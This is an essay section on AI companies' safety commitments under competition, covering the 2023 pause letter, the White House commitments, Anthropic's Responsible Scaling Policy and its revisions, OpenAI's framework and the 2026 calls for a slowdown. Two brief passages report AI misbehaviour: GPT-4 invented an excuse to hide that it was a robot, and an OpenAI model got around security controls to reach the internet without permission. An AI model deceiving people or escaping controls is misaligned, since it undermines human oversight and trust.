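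The index covers much more than safety testing, and a company could test carefully while disclosing little about its data or chips. Still, it offers some evidence on whether competition made companies more secretive. If competition were the main cause of secrecy, companies under similar pressure should have similar scores. Stanford HAI instead attributed the wide differences mainly to how much each company chose to prioritise transparency. IBM's score fits either explanation, because IBM was not competing to build the most capable model.

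## Safety commitments made under competition

The competition that sped up chatbot releases in 2023 also led companies to make safety promises. Between July and September 2023, seven American companies made commitments to the White House, four of them founded a safety association, and Anthropic published rules for when it would stop training a model. No one outside the companies could enforce these promises. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training, citing competition as one reason.

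### The request for a six-month pause

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on threats to human survival, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The institute dates the letter 22 March, eight days after GPT-4's release. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, signed it on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Elon Musk also signed, and the letter eventually had 31,810 signatories. It criticized an "out-of-control race" in recent months, which must include the rush after ChatGPT, but used GPT-4 as the threshold for the pause.

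The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that included every important developer. They wanted governments to impose it if companies could not arrange it quickly. During the pause, companies and independent experts would write shared safety rules, with outside auditors to check them. Work on existing models could continue.

No major developer announced such a pause. OpenAI said it was not training GPT-5, but it had not accepted the letter's terms and gave outsiders no way to verify this. Google went ahead with Gemini Ultra, which Epoch AI estimates took more than twice as much computation to train as GPT-4. Google announced the model less than nine months after the letter, so some of the training probably fell within the proposed six months. Musk's own start-up trained Grok that year without breaking the letter's terms, because Grok was weaker than GPT-4.

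The proposed ceiling at GPT-4's level would have held back OpenAI and perhaps Google while everyone else caught up. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader is less careful when its lead is narrower, so the shared rules would have had to improve safety enough to offset the tighter race afterwards.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raises a different objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. In his view, models were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone much, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. His argument is fair for experiments, though GPT-4 had already invented an excuse to hide from a worker that it was a robot. It is less convincing for rules and auditors, because these take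 years to set up and companies could have started before the models became dangerous.

### What companies promised the White House

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments. They promised to red-team their models inside and outside the company, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights from theft and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated images and audio, publish what their models can and can't do, study the risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024, but xAI and Mistral never joined.

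The July text of the White House commitments applied only to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, and it listed GPT-4 as one of the best. A company still catching up could therefore release a model as strong as GPT-4 without it being covered. In September the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the signer's own best, which closed most of that gap.

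The White House created no way to monitor the commitments, and only the one on public reporting required companies to publish anything. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looks for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had itself published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on about three-quarters of them, and the team settled the rest by discussion.

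The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple scored lowest with 13%. Every company had described its models' abilities, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had red-teamed for all the dangers on the White House's list, and only they had arranged to share non-public safety information with the government. This is close to what Askell and colleagues' argument implies, that companies do the most on the measures customers pay attention to.

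Protection of model weights was the weakest area. Eleven companies scored zero, and the average was 17%. Wang and colleagues also give the average as 22.9%, which can't be right, because the other five companies scored at most 66.7% each. Some of the zeros are excusable, because a company may keep quiet about its security to avoid helping thieves, and several signers mostly don't develop models of their own.

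The study measures what companies disclosed, which can be less than what they did. It also has no scores from before July 2023, so it can't show that the commitments changed anything. OpenAI, for example, had red-teamed GPT-4 at length before it made any such commitment. Still, the four companies with the highest scores were among those competing hardest, which weighs against the view that competition simply makes companies careless. They may also have had more safety staff, and the White House had written its questions with developers like them in mind.

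Those four companies had founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit industry association for the safe development of advanced AI, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The six members averaged 74% in the study, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The gap is more likely to exist because careful companies joined than because joining made them careful. Membership also earned most of them a point for sharing information about risks. In a race, the Forum would mainly be useful for letting competitors see one another's precautions, though outsiders see mostly its technical reports.

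### Anthropic's if-then policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy tied restraint to what Anthropic's models could do, whereas the pause letter had asked for a fixed period of restraint. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as a set of if-then commitments, under which the company had to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain dangerous ability.

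If tests showed that a new model could help people make biological weapons, ordinary safeguards, which Anthropic called ASL-2, would no longer be enough. The company would have to meet the next standard, ASL-3, which includes filters that catch dangerous questions and answers and better protection against theft of the model's weights. The model would have to wait until those safeguards were ready. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which said that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when safety work fell behind.

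A rule like this requires little of a company until the danger appears, which makes it much easier to accept than a six-month pause. But it works only if tests can show when a model has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic found that they often couldn't. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available before such studies ended.

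Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. When it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, its practice was to assume that it had. The activation is the best evidence that the policy changed the company's behaviour, because Anthropic says it developed its filters to comply. In the same month, however, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that few employees could steal a model and that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards. That reasoning may be sound, but the change also shows that a written standard does little to constrain a company that can rewrite it in the month it first has to meet it.

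Anthropic's 2023 policy required a full assessment after every three months of improvements to a model. In October 2024 the company lengthened this interval to six months, after finding that the shorter one led its teams to run tests often rather than well.

### Who copied whom

Anthropic hoped that rivals would imitate the policy. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how he thinks it works. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and reporters sometimes have the same effect. Published safety methods can also spread because anyone may use them.

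Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of its own. That timing fits OpenAI, which published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's policy, which is longer than "a few months" suggests.

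Governments were also asking for such documents. Before the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies on a list of subjects that included "responsible capability scaling". Companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did so. Google DeepMind released its framework the week before the next summit, in Seoul, where companies signed a new set of commitments. The timing is therefore at least as consistent with pressure from governments as with pressure from Anthropic.

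The policies' content is better evidence of imitation than their dates. Like Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's set levels of dangerous ability in advance and tie safeguards to them, a design the White House commitments did not require. Anthropic also says that some companies have since installed filters against biological weapons similar to its own, and that California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to publish frameworks of this kind. The laws matter most because a company can't withdraw from them when they become inconvenient. However, Anthropic is not a neutral source on its own influence, and it names no company that admits to copying it.

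Other practices spread less. Wang and colleagues found that at the end of 2024 only Anthropic had disclosed a programme for detecting threats from its own staff, though all the signers had promised to invest in one. Companies give up less by publishing a policy than by holding back a model, so the race to the top may well be real for measures that require little sacrifice but weak for those that require more.

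Amodei concedes that although a leading company has more influence on others, it also speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

### Promises that depend on rivals

The usual objection to voluntary safety commitments is that companies will keep them only until doing so hurts their business. If a rival releases a dangerous model without safeguards, a careful company that holds back loses customers, and the danger exists anyway. Two leading developers have since included versions of this argument in their policies.

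In April 2025, OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The full *Preparedness Framework* allows this only if OpenAI rigorously confirms what the rival has done, judges that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announces the change publicly, and keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

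These conditions are stricter than some of the criticism suggested, and OpenAI would break its own rules if it used the clause without announcing it. But OpenAI decides whether the conditions hold, and the one about overall risk is easier to meet than it looks. Suppose a careless rival's model creates a 2% yearly chance of some disaster, and weaker safeguards at OpenAI would raise it to 2.1%. OpenAI could reasonably call the difference small. If five more companies then reasoned the same way and each added the same amount, the chance would reach 2.6%, although none of them had made a meaningful difference alone. The requirement to stay stricter than the rival also limits OpenAI little if the rival has almost no safeguards.

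The update came shortly after the reports that OpenAI had cut its testing time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the risks the framework covers, which Fortune (2025) reported made it voluntary to test models for their ability to spread disinformation. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and promised to address it through usage rules and investigations. OpenAI did not mention rivals, but the change fits Askell and colleagues' argument about which tests a hurried company would drop first.

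Anthropic went further when it revised its safety policy in February 2026. The old policy had committed it to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. The new one separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the industry-wide measures, Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It also attributed the change to ambiguous tests, the lack of government action and security standards that no company could meet by itself. In a statement to Business Insider, relayed by Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition".

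The new policy does contain some promises to delay, but they depend on where competitors stand.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can greatly speed up research, and no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it keeps a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | Match or exceed them, and delay until it can |
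| A competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Try hard to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The list has no promise to delay when competitors are close behind and at least one of them is careless. A promise would be most useful in that situation, which fairly describes a crowded race.

Anthropic added other duties in exchange. It must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, submit some of those reports to outside reviewers, and grade itself publicly on a list of safety goals. The employee who led the revision defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, writing that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. The employee had pushed for the change for about a year and hoped that other companies would follow.

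Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken a promise, and that some now considered all such commitments worthless. Many expected the company to make an effort, but not one that would interfere much with its business.

On the evidence, the objection is mostly right about pauses but too pessimistic about everything else. Anthropic kept its filters and published more than before, but it gave up its promise to pause, which had never been tested. The company acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others went ahead, had "not yet arisen". The expectation that a rival would move first was enough. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the fourth revision since February, keeps the same reasoning.

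### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They feared that AI would soon automate AI research and that progress would then outrun human control. They wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support international work on the tools for a joint slowdown, but did not ask for the slowdown itself.

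Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development in September. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that governments then seek agreement with countries such as China. Anthropic immediately committed to accepting the evaluators. Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the call within days, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. That same month, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet without permission, according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

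On 30 November Amodei published an outline for a law, which included a mandatory waiting period between training a model that advances the frontier and using it to improve the next generation. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days but Anthropic adopted only 14 for itself, and took the gap as a sign of competitive pressure.

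The length of the wait matters because researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. If the new model made their work 20% faster, they would lose about three days of progress at the old pace during a 14-day wait, and 18 during a 90-day wait. A company that waited alone would lose that time to its competitors. A law could make the longer wait tolerable because American competitors would lose time too, much as China's approval rule stopped domestic companies from gaining by skipping an assessment. The law would not bind developers abroad. Amodei also thinks some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without the government's help.

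Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The February policy did not obviously require the delay, so the delay seems to have gone beyond Anthropic's written promises. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay the same day, proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

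Some critics doubt that the companies are sincere. Earlier in the year the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that a previous appeal from Anthropic was not "a genuine call to slow down", and that Musk would never slow down. Musk's endorsement in September doesn't refute this, because endorsing a slowdown doesn't commit him to slowing down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Anthropic was ahead when it proposed a slowdown. However, a waiting period for models that advance the frontier would mainly slow whichever company was ahead, which in November 2026 meant Anthropic as much as any other company.
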